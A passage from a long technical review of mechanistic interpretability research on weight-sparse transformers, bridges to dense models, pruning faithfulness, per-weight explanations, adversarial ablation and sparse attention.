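The accounts of harder tasks are less complete. When the model tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that defines its value. A second head uses that name to find the type and copy it to where the variable appears again. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers believe this is the algorithm, but the circuit doesn't separate cleanly into parts with one meaning each. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model behind the bracket and variable circuits, so others can check both accounts.

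### What the sparse weights do not show

In the more complex circuits, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be efficient. Another possibility is that the models are too narrow, since their hidden layers have thousands of units, while a typical SAE has millions of latents.

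The size of an activation can also carry information, as it does in the depth channel. To find out how common this is, the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch and measured the task loss again. Many circuits could still do their tasks. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more non-zero weights tended to do better under this change, although the results were noisy. Circuits, however, are smaller in models with fewer non-zero weights.

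This is a plausible example of relocation. As connections become scarcer, a model may get more use out of each one by sending graded values through it. The circuit then has fewer edges, but describing only when each node is on leaves out more of what the model uses. Graded values can be easy to understand. For example, some key channels grow steadily through the text so that a head attends more to recent tokens. But a person still has to explain the values as well as the connections, and edge counts do not include that work.

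The individual weights are only partly understood. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found robust descriptions for about 15 percent of the non-zero weights it sampled in one of these models. OpenAI says that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### The price of sparsity, and what width buys

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A weaker model may have simpler circuits only because it does less, so examining a single sparse model cannot show whether sparsity is worthwhile. Comparing models at equal loss avoids this problem.

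Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both sides of the trade-off. Doubling the number of channels on each side of a matrix gives it four times as many entries, so the fraction that are non-zero falls to a quarter of what it was. The model has the same number of connections but more neurons and more ways to connect them. This fits the argument that features share neurons when neurons are scarce. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that, in their models with sparse activations, a moderate increase in width made up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity.

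Training for longer, by contrast, lowered the loss on ordinary text but generally made the circuits larger. So a model may become less readable as it gets better at predicting text, even if the number of non-zero weights stays the same.

The researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem, along with the amount of computing power needed for training. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

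Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Non-zero weights scattered irregularly through a matrix do not form solid blocks, so the fast units mostly multiply by zero. Training is less efficient still, because the optimiser has to process every weight that might return from zero. The researchers expect better software to help, but argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones.

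Training frontier models this way would take too much compute, so Gao, in a summary of the work, describes the main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a theory of how such systems work. In a comment on the summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asks how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper concedes that even under optimistic assumptions the circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

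### Whether the findings carry over to dense models

Findings about a sparse model apply to a dense one only if the two compute in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found indirect evidence that they do by comparing the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The same tokens tended to be hard for both, and the losses correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models that started from different random weights. But this compares only outputs, and models with similar outputs can rely on different features, as the two regressions with postcode and shop address did.

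To make a more direct connection, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. At each layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Let h_d and h_s be the activations of the dense and sparse models at some layer, f and g the bridges in the two directions, and S and D the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models. Training pushes the outputs of two hybrids towards the dense model's own output y:

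$$S(f(h_d)) \approx y, \qquad D(g(h_s)) \approx y.$$

The first hybrid starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, and the second does the reverse. Training also pushes the bridges' translations to match the other model's actual activations, and the sparse model is still trained to predict text. If this works at every layer, the two models should hold the same useful information at corresponding points, though their layers could still compute it differently.

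The researchers then used the bridges to edit the dense model. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks. They gave the models a double-quoted string and calculated the change that would give the channel the value it has for a single-quoted string. They then translated that change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which sharply increased the probability of a closing single quotation mark. In a second test, they edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". This made the dense model more likely to end a "return True" line with a colon, as if it were a "while True" line, but the effect was weaker.

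These edits show that a person can use a readable channel in one model to find a direction that affects another. As with any patch, success doesn't show that the dense model normally uses that direction in the same way. Training the bridges to carry information the dense model can use may also make such effects easier to produce. One could test whether the dense model normally relies on the direction by removing it, instead of adding to it, and checking whether the model can still track the quotation mark. The published tests cover two simple tasks, and the researchers call them preliminary.

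A bridged sparse model is also a description of the dense one, so it can leave things out, as an SAE can. But it might only need to cover a narrow range of inputs. Gao and colleagues propose training one on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than describing everything a frontier model does.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for shared circuits more directly. They trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The overlap between groups of connections in the dense version and those in a version with 75 percent of its weights at zero was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the ten most important attention heads in each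 model was much higher when a fixed rule broke ties among the many heads with equal scores, because the rule selected the same heads in both models. It fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

This gives little support to the idea that sparse and dense models share circuits, but it doesn't refute it, because two networks can carry out the same algorithm with different heads and connections. A better comparison would change an intermediate result, such as the type of quotation mark, in both models and check whether they respond alike. The 75 percent sparsity level is also far from one non-zero weight in 1,000.

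An alternative is to look for sparse connections inside a dense model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so people can ablate it and trace its connections. The method chooses A and B to minimise

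$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

where h is an activation from the original model and K the number of non-zero entries allowed. This penalises a description. Whatever the matrix does that AB cannot reproduce goes into the error, and the method accepts larger errors on activations that seldom occur.

When only one matrix was replaced, the circuits needed fewer edges than comparable transcoder circuits, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. Errors accumulate when every attention and MLP matrix is replaced. GPT-2 Small then had a next-token loss of 3.90, and further training of the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44. That training optimized for predicting text, not for matching the original model, so it could have moved the computation away from GPT-2's. The lower loss therefore doesn't show that the repaired model still describes the original.

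Yan and colleagues compared this version of GPT-2 with a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start, which reached a loss of 3.45. On two of four tasks, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly reduced performance or improved it, so those circuits failed the necessity test. The sparse-trained model had only about 68 percent of its weights at zero and no limit on its activations, so this result does not contradict the collapse that Gao and colleagues observed. The model may also have done poorly on those two tasks before ablation, leaving little performance to lose.

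## Whether the small circuits are the ones the model uses

A circuit that performs a task on its own may still work differently from the model it came from, because the circuit search penalises only a description of the model. Jacob Drori tested for this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, his February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work.

### The replication

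Drori trained four two-layer transformers on a dataset of simple stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels. The other three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and between one in 500 and one in 64 of their weights non-zero. He then searched for circuits for three tasks.

| Task | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | Match "he" or "she" to the name |
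| Two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" | Match "him" or "her" to the first name |
| Question mark | "why do you want that key?" | End the sentence with a question mark or a full stop |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the number of non-zero weights ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 million across the four models.

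The circuits also looked understandable. In the circuit for the two-names task, one node is active on male names. An attention head reads this node and attends most strongly to the beginning of the prompt, so its output depends mostly on the first name. If that name is female, the output lowers the score of "him".

Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He switched to zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, although a commenter on his post reported generally finding the opposite.

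### Differences between the circuit and the full model

Drori ran the same prompts through the pruned and unpruned models and compared their activations. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes none of the head's query or key nodes, so its version of the head attends equally to every token. The circuit can still do the task because its value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. With eight tokens, for example, a value of +1 or −1 on the name becomes an output of about +0.125 or −0.125, and the sign still indicates the gender.

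This circuit shows what the head copies but not how it finds the name. If a prompt contained both a man's and a woman's name, a reader would expect the head to average them, but the head in the full model might select one.

Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and full models. In a circuit for the two-names task, one node's activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him". In the full model, that activation did not depend on the first name. The activation of a node in a question-mark circuit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model. In both cases, a label based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong for the full model.

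A third example is less serious. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. Its activation was lower for female names in both models, so it separated the two groups either way. Pruning may have removed an input that was active on every name.

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The result is nonsense, such as "when rita went to the woods, when", and there is no reason for the full model to predict it. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these continuations with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The circuit probably uses gender information that the full model contains, but the pruning created the link from gender to "when" and "is".

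The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is still somewhat informative, and it suggests a control for other experiments. Researchers could also search for circuits for nonsense versions of a task, and treat the real task's circuit as evidence only if it is much smaller than the nonsense versions' circuits. Srivastava and colleagues used random concepts as the same kind of control for concept bottlenecks.

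### Circuits that fail on same-gender prompts

Two different circuits can solve the two-names task on the prompts used for pruning, because every prompt named one man and one woman. A circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second name. Drori calls these the good circuit and the bad circuit. They disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the good circuit predicts "him" and the bad one predicts "her".

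The full model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89 percent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent on same-gender ones. Drori repeated the search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit reached the required task loss of 0.15 in 77 runs. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so in those runs the search had found only the bad circuit.

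Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the good circuit. A model that relied only on the second name could not get 81 percent, but the full model might use both rules and give the first name more weight. That would fit the fall from 89 to 81 percent. The bad circuit would then be a real but minor part of the model, and pruning would have kept it because either rule is enough on opposite-gender prompts. The circuit would still misrepresent the model by leaving out the rule that usually determines the answer.

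The differences between runs are another problem. A researcher who ran the search once would see a small circuit with a low loss and not know that another random seed would have given a circuit that behaves in the opposite way on new prompts. Repeating the search is an easy check, but agreement between runs would not prove that the circuit is faithful, because every run could find the same shortcut.

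### How pruning can produce a misleading circuit

Pruning can remove nodes that the model uses if their effects cancel. Suppose three nodes add 3, 2 and −2 to the score of the correct answer. Removing the second and third together leaves the total at 3, so the remaining one-node circuit reproduces the output exactly. But ablating only the second node would lower the score to 1, and ablating only the third would raise it to 5, so the model's output depends on both.

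The same freedom can create behaviour that the model does not have. Suppose that after a woman's name, four nodes add 3, 2, −2 and −3 to the score of a nonsense answer. These add up to zero, so the full model does not favour the answer. If the search removes the last two, the score becomes 5. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ different subsets of 30, and a search guided by the task loss can look for the ones where the remainders add up usefully. Drori cites earlier work in which masking parts of a network with random weights gave good performance on image tasks. That network had learned nothing, so the selection of parts must have supplied the solution. (The better-known "lottery ticket" hypothesis concerns subnetworks that perform well after further training, whereas these weights remained random.)

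LayerNorm gives the search another advantage, because its output does not depend on the overall scale of its input. Drori found that activations entering the final LayerNorm were smaller in the pruned model, so LayerNorm enlarged them more. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 2, and LayerNorm divides by 2, giving an output of 1. If pruning leaves three of these nodes, their total is only 0.3. But if pruning also removes enough other activity that LayerNorm divides by 0.3, the output is again 1, and the three nodes appear to do work that took 20 in the full model.

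To prevent this, Drori recorded the numbers LayerNorm divided by in the full model and used the same numbers in the pruned one. In the example, the three nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.15. Circuits became much larger at the same task loss, which supports his explanation of why they had been so small. On same-gender prompts, freezing LayerNorm this way made circuits from the 3,072-channel model generalise better but made those from the 1,024-channel model generalise worse. Drori had not expected this. An unlucky choice of search settings might explain it, because he tuned them once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs. He still recommends freezing LayerNorm, but it evidently does not make circuits faithful by itself.

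These results concern the pruning method, and Drori says they reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He also doubts his choice to set pruned nodes to zero. Setting them to their averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, so it is uncertain how many of their circuits have the same faults. Using averages does not rule out cancellation, since the search can still choose which nodes to fix at a constant.

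Their bracket-counting circuit is better supported than the circuits that have only passed tests of size, sufficiency and necessity, because it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. Most of Drori's counterexamples would have failed this kind of check.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test weight-sparse training without extracting a circuit. They set one weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact and record where its predictions change on ordinary text. A language model uses those places to write a rule for when the weight matters, as a short Python function. The researchers then test the rule on text the language model has not seen.

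This avoids the cancellation problem, because nobody chooses a convenient set of parts to remove together. The standard for an explanation is also stricter than with a task circuit, because a rule has to hold wherever the weight matters in the text, including in contexts that no researcher thought to turn into a task.

Let L₀ be the model's normal loss and L_off its loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. The researchers measure the loss again with the weight restored only where the rule applies (L_rule), and once more with it restored only where the rule does not apply (L_else). The recovery score r and the inverse score v are

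$$r = 1-\frac{L_{\text{rule}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}, \qquad v = 1-\frac{L_{\text{else}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}.$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.34004, while restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.34036. The recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1, so most of the weight's effect on the loss occurs where the rule applies. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules that apply almost everywhere. A rule that applied to a random half of the text would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

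One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0. A neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and their rules separate single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. In one of Drori's sparse models, a neuron is active on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Three of its input weights lower its activation on words such as "thought" and "believed", an effect that someone looking only at the texts that activate the neuron would miss.

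The study covers Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model of Drori's, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The language model that writes the rules proposes about 100 for each weight, so the best one may fit the original text by luck. The strictest count therefore includes a weight only if its score on new text passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. By this count, 15 percent of the sampled non-zero weights are interpretable in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in the two dense models.

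The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models. Both ends are higher than the corresponding strict figures, so the abstract must be using a looser count. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the conference ICML, reports that 17 to 35 percent of weights in sparse models and 5 to 9 percent in dense ones passed on a single sample of new text. To see how much this depends on the sample, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight on ten separate samples. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores in the sparse models but 47 percent in Pythia, so many dense weights that passed once probably passed by chance.

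The share of weights counted as interpretable also depends on which language model is used to find the rules. Stronger language models found more rules, and the share differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four tested. The models being studied ranked in the same order with all four. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that weights are easier to interpret in sparse models than it is for any particular percentage.

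### The weights without an explanation

Even in Gao and colleagues' model, about 85 percent of the non-zero weights fail the strict count. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of the model's parameters are still explained, because a weight of zero needs no explanation. This is true of the parameters as a whole, but finding out what the model relies on requires looking at the non-zero ones.

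Some of these weights may have simple explanations that the method cannot express. The rules can use only tokens and their near neighbours, so they cannot capture the fact that a phrase refers to a person. The range of text a rule can use also matters for one weight in the string-closing circuit, which lowers the chance of a closing quotation mark where the string should stay open. Whether a mark opens or closes a string depends on the text before it. A rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, and allowing it to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

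Other weights have effects too small to distinguish from numerical noise. The speech-verb neuron has 86 non-zero input weights, and removing any one of the 66 weakest had no measurable effect on the sampled text. Weights with larger effects were more likely to have a rule, so the interpretable weights probably account for a larger share of the model's performance than of its weights. But many small effects can add up, and removing a single weight understates its importance if another part of the model can compensate.

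The remaining possibility is that some weights serve several unrelated purposes, as polysemantic neurons do. The study does not establish how many of the failures have this cause. A failed rule is therefore not evidence of hidden reliance on a particular feature, but the interpretable weights do not rule it out either. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

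### Ablating the rest of the model at random or adversarially

If a circuit is complete, removing any combination of the other parts should leave the answer unchanged. Ordinary pruning tests only the removal of all of them at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) test other combinations in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a dense language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Their sparsity penalty applies to this decomposition and favours using few pieces on any one input. Training the decomposition also requires the model's output to be preserved when the supposedly unneeded pieces are weakened or removed, either at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination.

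They then ran two searches for the pieces that produce "her" in "The princess lost her crown." One was an ordinary search, and the other required the pieces it found to withstand random and adversarial ablation. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for different ways of treating the left-out pieces.

| Circuit | Left-out pieces removed | Weakened at random | Weakened by an adversary |
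|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial search, 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit seems better at the task than the full model, which is a reason to doubt that the model uses it. The search rewarded a high probability of "her" rather than agreement with the full model, so it could discard pieces that make other words more likely. The circuit fails completely under adversarial ablation, so the omitted pieces do influence the answer.

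The six pieces do, however, correspond almost exactly to the most important pieces in the two main pathways of the larger circuit. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female to the position where the model predicts the pronoun, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The small circuit is a reasonable summary of the main influences, but it is misleading because it leaves out others that also matter.

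Random ablation failed to expose this. Weakening the left-out pieces at random left them at half strength on average, so they could still support the answer. A damaging combination is also unlikely to come up by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues report that circuits found with random ablation alone often seemed unfaithful too. Passing a random test therefore shows little more than that the answer does not depend on one exact combination of removals.

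Passing an adversarial test is stronger evidence, but it is harder to decide what counts as passing, because the adversary improves its attack step by step and longer attacks do more damage. For the decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence between the original output and the output under attack (0 for identical predictions) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their decomposition is not robust to the longer attacks, but argue that complete robustness would be undesirable.

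An adversary with enough freedom can break a correct explanation by combining small, irrelevant effects, just as a pruning search can combine them into a circuit for nonsense. Requiring the adversary to choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of texts keeps it from exploiting accidents of one sentence. Even then, attacking the circuit for one pronoun lowered the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, and that circuit has 150 pieces, which is a lot to read.

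*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the opposite approach, replacing each ablated component with the constant that minimises the loss, so that the component's measured importance does not include the disruption caused by a badly chosen replacement. This gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. Given Drori's results, small size and low loss are not enough to show that a circuit is faithful. Constants fitted to the loss may also help the circuit do the task.

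The results of an ablation test also depend on whether it removes nodes or edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* points out that removing only the nodes outside a circuit leaves all the connections between the remaining nodes in place, including those the circuit's diagram omits. The test is then run on a circuit with more edges than the diagram shows.

### Testing what the nodes mean

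None of these tests shows that a person has interpreted the nodes correctly. Causal scrubbing does test this. To test the claim that a node carries the gender of the first name, a researcher would replace its activation with one from another prompt whose first name has the same gender, and give the parts outside the circuit activations from unrelated prompts. If the full model finds the gender through those other parts, it should then make mistakes. Drawing the replacements from different prompts would also make the omitted parts unlikely to still cancel. Drori thinks this is the right direction but that causal scrubbing may be too strict. A circuit could fail because it leaves out minor influences, even if it describes the main computation correctly.

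A simpler check is to change the same node in the circuit and in the full model. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* proposes that changing a node inside the circuit should affect the outputs of both in the same way, while changing one outside it should not affect the behaviour. This check would probably have exposed Drori's node, which carries the gender of the first name only after pruning. Reversing the node's sign at the last token for a prompt with a different first name should make the circuit's answer match that name, but the full model never used the node for this.

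Prediction on new inputs requires no ablation, so it is the test least open to the artefacts that affect pruning, but its value depends on the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-piece circuit still predicted "her" when they replaced "princess" with "lady", although it had failed the adversarial test. Drori's same-gender prompts were more informative because the two possible rules led to different answers on them.

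Success on new inputs cannot prove that the computation is the same, either. Lange gives the example of two models that multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They agree on every input. Imperfect models are easier to tell apart, because different methods usually produce different mistakes, like those the bracket-counting circuit predicted.

Drori proposes settling on a good measure of faithfulness, building it into the pruning search and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. In his first attempt at such a measure, he ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when he ablated each one alone, and found that the circuits contained few of the top nodes. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no apparent meaning. He suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, in which case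 a circuit could omit them and still describe how the model chooses its answer.

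## Sparse attention and what it leaves to other parts

Even when almost all of a transformer's weights are zero, its attention heads can still read from every earlier token, so some researchers have made the attention pattern itself sparse. An attention head gives each token it can read an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors stored at those tokens. If a head reading a film review gives "dull" a weight of 0.7, "plot" 0.3 and the other 50 words exactly zero, the pattern looks like a list of the words that determined the model's verdict.

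### An early objection

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, argued that such a list can be misleading. The weights apply to hidden states, the vectors that earlier layers compute for each token, and each hidden state mixes information from many tokens. In "not a good film", for example, the state at "good" may also contain the "not". In the extreme case, a classifier puts all its attention weight on the last token's hidden state. This is the sparsest possible attention pattern, but that state can summarise the whole text.

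They tested this on two sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST, and a topic dataset, 20News. The models were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, and small transformers, all with a final attention step that combined the hidden states. The usual softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they compared it with sparsemax, which finds the non-negative weights adding up to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Like SoLU, sparsemax changes the model without adding a penalty term.

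Meister and colleagues estimated importance using gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in a token or hidden state. The table gives the rank correlation between importance and attention weight, first for softmax and then for sparsemax.

| Model and dataset | Attention and hidden states | Attention and input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
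| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

Sparse attention was usually a better guide to which hidden states mattered, partly because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the average. Sparse attention was not consistently better for input tokens, and it was much worse for the transformer on IMDb. When the researchers measured importance by deleting tokens one at a time, the correlation between attention and input importance rose in three cases and fell in three.

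They also measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread across tokens, on a scale from 0 (all from one token) to 1 (equal from every token). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. In a 100-token text, a value of 0.72 would correspond to an even spread over about 28 tokens.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may spread information to other hidden states, but their evidence is weak. Hidden states were slightly less mixed with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons. Meister and colleagues also report that the importance of inputs becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser, but their correlations are negative, which would mean the opposite.

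A related experiment, which did not involve sparsity, shows more clearly that information can move. The researchers forced a BiLSTM to use a very different attention pattern from the original. With the rest of the network fixed, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 90 to 76 percent. When they trained the whole network, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even though the attention pattern differed just as much from the original, so the network had evidently found another way to get the information to the output. Meister and colleagues also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made their own measure more useful for explaining decisions.

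### Making attention sparse after training

More recently, Draye and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty to the attention of language models that had already been trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, co-written by Florent Draye, describes how they adapted this approach from an earlier model called SPARTAN. They continue training the model with the penalty, so the penalty acts on the model itself and the result is a new model with different weights.

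Each connection between two tokens has a gate that multiplies its attention weight by 0 or 1. The L0 penalty is the expected number of open gates. During training, each gate opens at random with an adjustable probability, so the expected number changes smoothly and gradient descent can reduce it.

Draye and colleagues set a target for the next-token loss and make attention as sparse as they can without exceeding it:

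$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\text{CE}-\tau)\Big].$$

Here |A_ℓ| is the number of open gates in layer ℓ, CE is the next-token loss and τ is the target. λ now multiplies the loss, whereas in the earlier formulas it multiplied the sparsity measure. Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights θ to lower the total and adjusting λ to raise it. For OLMo-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the target was 2.29. If the loss is 2.35, λ rises and accurate prediction counts for more, while a loss of 2.25 lowers λ, so closing gates counts for more.

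The researchers applied the method to GPT-2, a Llama model with one billion parameters and OLMo-7B. They could keep the original loss with only about 0.4 percent of attention connections active. In a 512-token text, the length they used for OLMo, a head has 131,328 possible connections, so 0.4 percent would be about 525, or roughly one per token. Training OLMo took 14 days on a single GPU. This makes the method far more practical for existing models than training with almost all weights at zero, although it leaves the MLP layers dense.

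The sparse OLMo performed about as well as the original on several benchmarks. In a preliminary test of finding facts in long texts, the sparse Llama scored 91.9 percent on one task and 92.2 percent on another, compared with 91.8 and 92.5 percent for the dense version. These tests matter because an unchanged average loss can hide changes in behaviour. If the loss rises by 0.5 on one token in a hundred and falls by about 0.005 on the rest, the average stays the same, but the model may have lost an uncommon ability.

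### Patterns and circuits that are easier to read

In a small experiment, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse transformer and an ordinary one to add two-digit numbers, and both gave correct answers. In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the corresponding digits of the two numbers, and a later layer dealt with the carry. The ordinary model's attention patterns showed the procedure much less clearly. The sparse model's patterns show which digits it combines, but not how the MLP layers turn them into a sum.

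Some of the connections that disappear probably carried little information. In the later layers of ordinary GPT-2, a large share of attention goes to the marker at the beginning of the text. A head's attention weight has to go somewhere, even when there is nothing useful to copy. The gates remove this requirement, and in the sparse version attention to the marker falls to almost zero in those layers. Reading the original pattern as a list of important inputs would therefore overstate the marker's importance.

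The researchers used two standard tasks to test whether circuits also became smaller. In one, the model must continue "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". In the other, it must complete a range of years so that the end year is later than the start year. They ranked attention heads by activation patching and kept only the most important ones.

For a single prompt, the sparse versions of GPT-2 and Llama needed about a third as many heads to recover 90 percent of the full model's preference for the right answer. They needed 50 to 100 times fewer connections between heads for a single prompt, and 20 to 50 times fewer when the researchers averaged the importance scores across prompts.

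The penalty accounts for some of this reduction, because a head whose gates are all closed copies nothing and so has no important connections to count. Even so, a person tracing the computation has much less to examine. The reduction also simplifies attribution graphs, which trace influence between transcoder latents.

### Whether the sparse model explains the original

A smaller circuit in the sparse model may use heads that the original circuit did not. On the two tasks, Draye and colleagues found that about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2. How much this exceeds chance depends on how many heads were compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of 10 would share 7 percent on average, while two random lists of 60 would share 42 percent.

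The overlap was much lower for individual connections between tokens, about 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. This low overlap may exaggerate how much of the computation changed. If the strongest connections in the original model often lead to the beginning of the text, and the sparse model drops them, the overlap will be low even if the useful connections stay the same.

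Draye and colleagues say their goal is to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, not to preserve the original circuit, so they do not regard the differences as a failure. On that view, the sparse model should be judged in its own right. If a developer deploys it in place of the original, an accurate account of its circuits describes the system that people use.

The same account doesn't explain the original model. One head in the sparse GPT-2 may supply the name "John" while the original uses a different head, or several. To find out whether disabling that head would stop the original from giving the right name, a reviewer would have to repeat the test on the original, using the sparse circuit only as a suggestion of where to look.

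The low overlap also bears on whether most attention is redundant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that many attention patterns may be noise, since performance hardly changes without them. But the model kept training as it lost those connections, for 1.2 million steps in GPT-2's case, and could have learned to replace them. Closing the same gates in the original model without further training would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss barely rose, the connections would have been dispensable, while a large rise would mean that the original model relied on them and the extra training had found a substitute.

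### Where the work of attention could go

The penalty counts connections but not how much information each one carries, so it can favour collecting information in one place. Suppose ten later tokens each need information about ten earlier ones. Reading it directly takes 100 connections. If one token in between first gathers the information, that takes 10 connections, and the later tokens need only 10 more to read it from there, for a total of 20. But each later token now appears to depend on a single token. A person could recover the full list by tracing both layers, provided they knew that the token in between relayed the information. Meister and colleagues' objection applies here too, but in this case the penalty itself encourages the model to mix the hidden states.

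The MLP layers could also take over some of attention's work. They cannot move information between tokens, but they can do more processing on the information that arrives. They can also predict from the current token what attention used to supply. The MLP layers could change during training, which adjusted all of GPT-2's weights and made smaller corrections to OLMo's attention and MLP weights.

Draye and colleagues do not measure whether work shifted in either of these ways. Their circuit experiments rank attention heads and the connections between them. They also say that the sparse circuits involve fewer MLPs, but the count does not show how much each MLP contributes.

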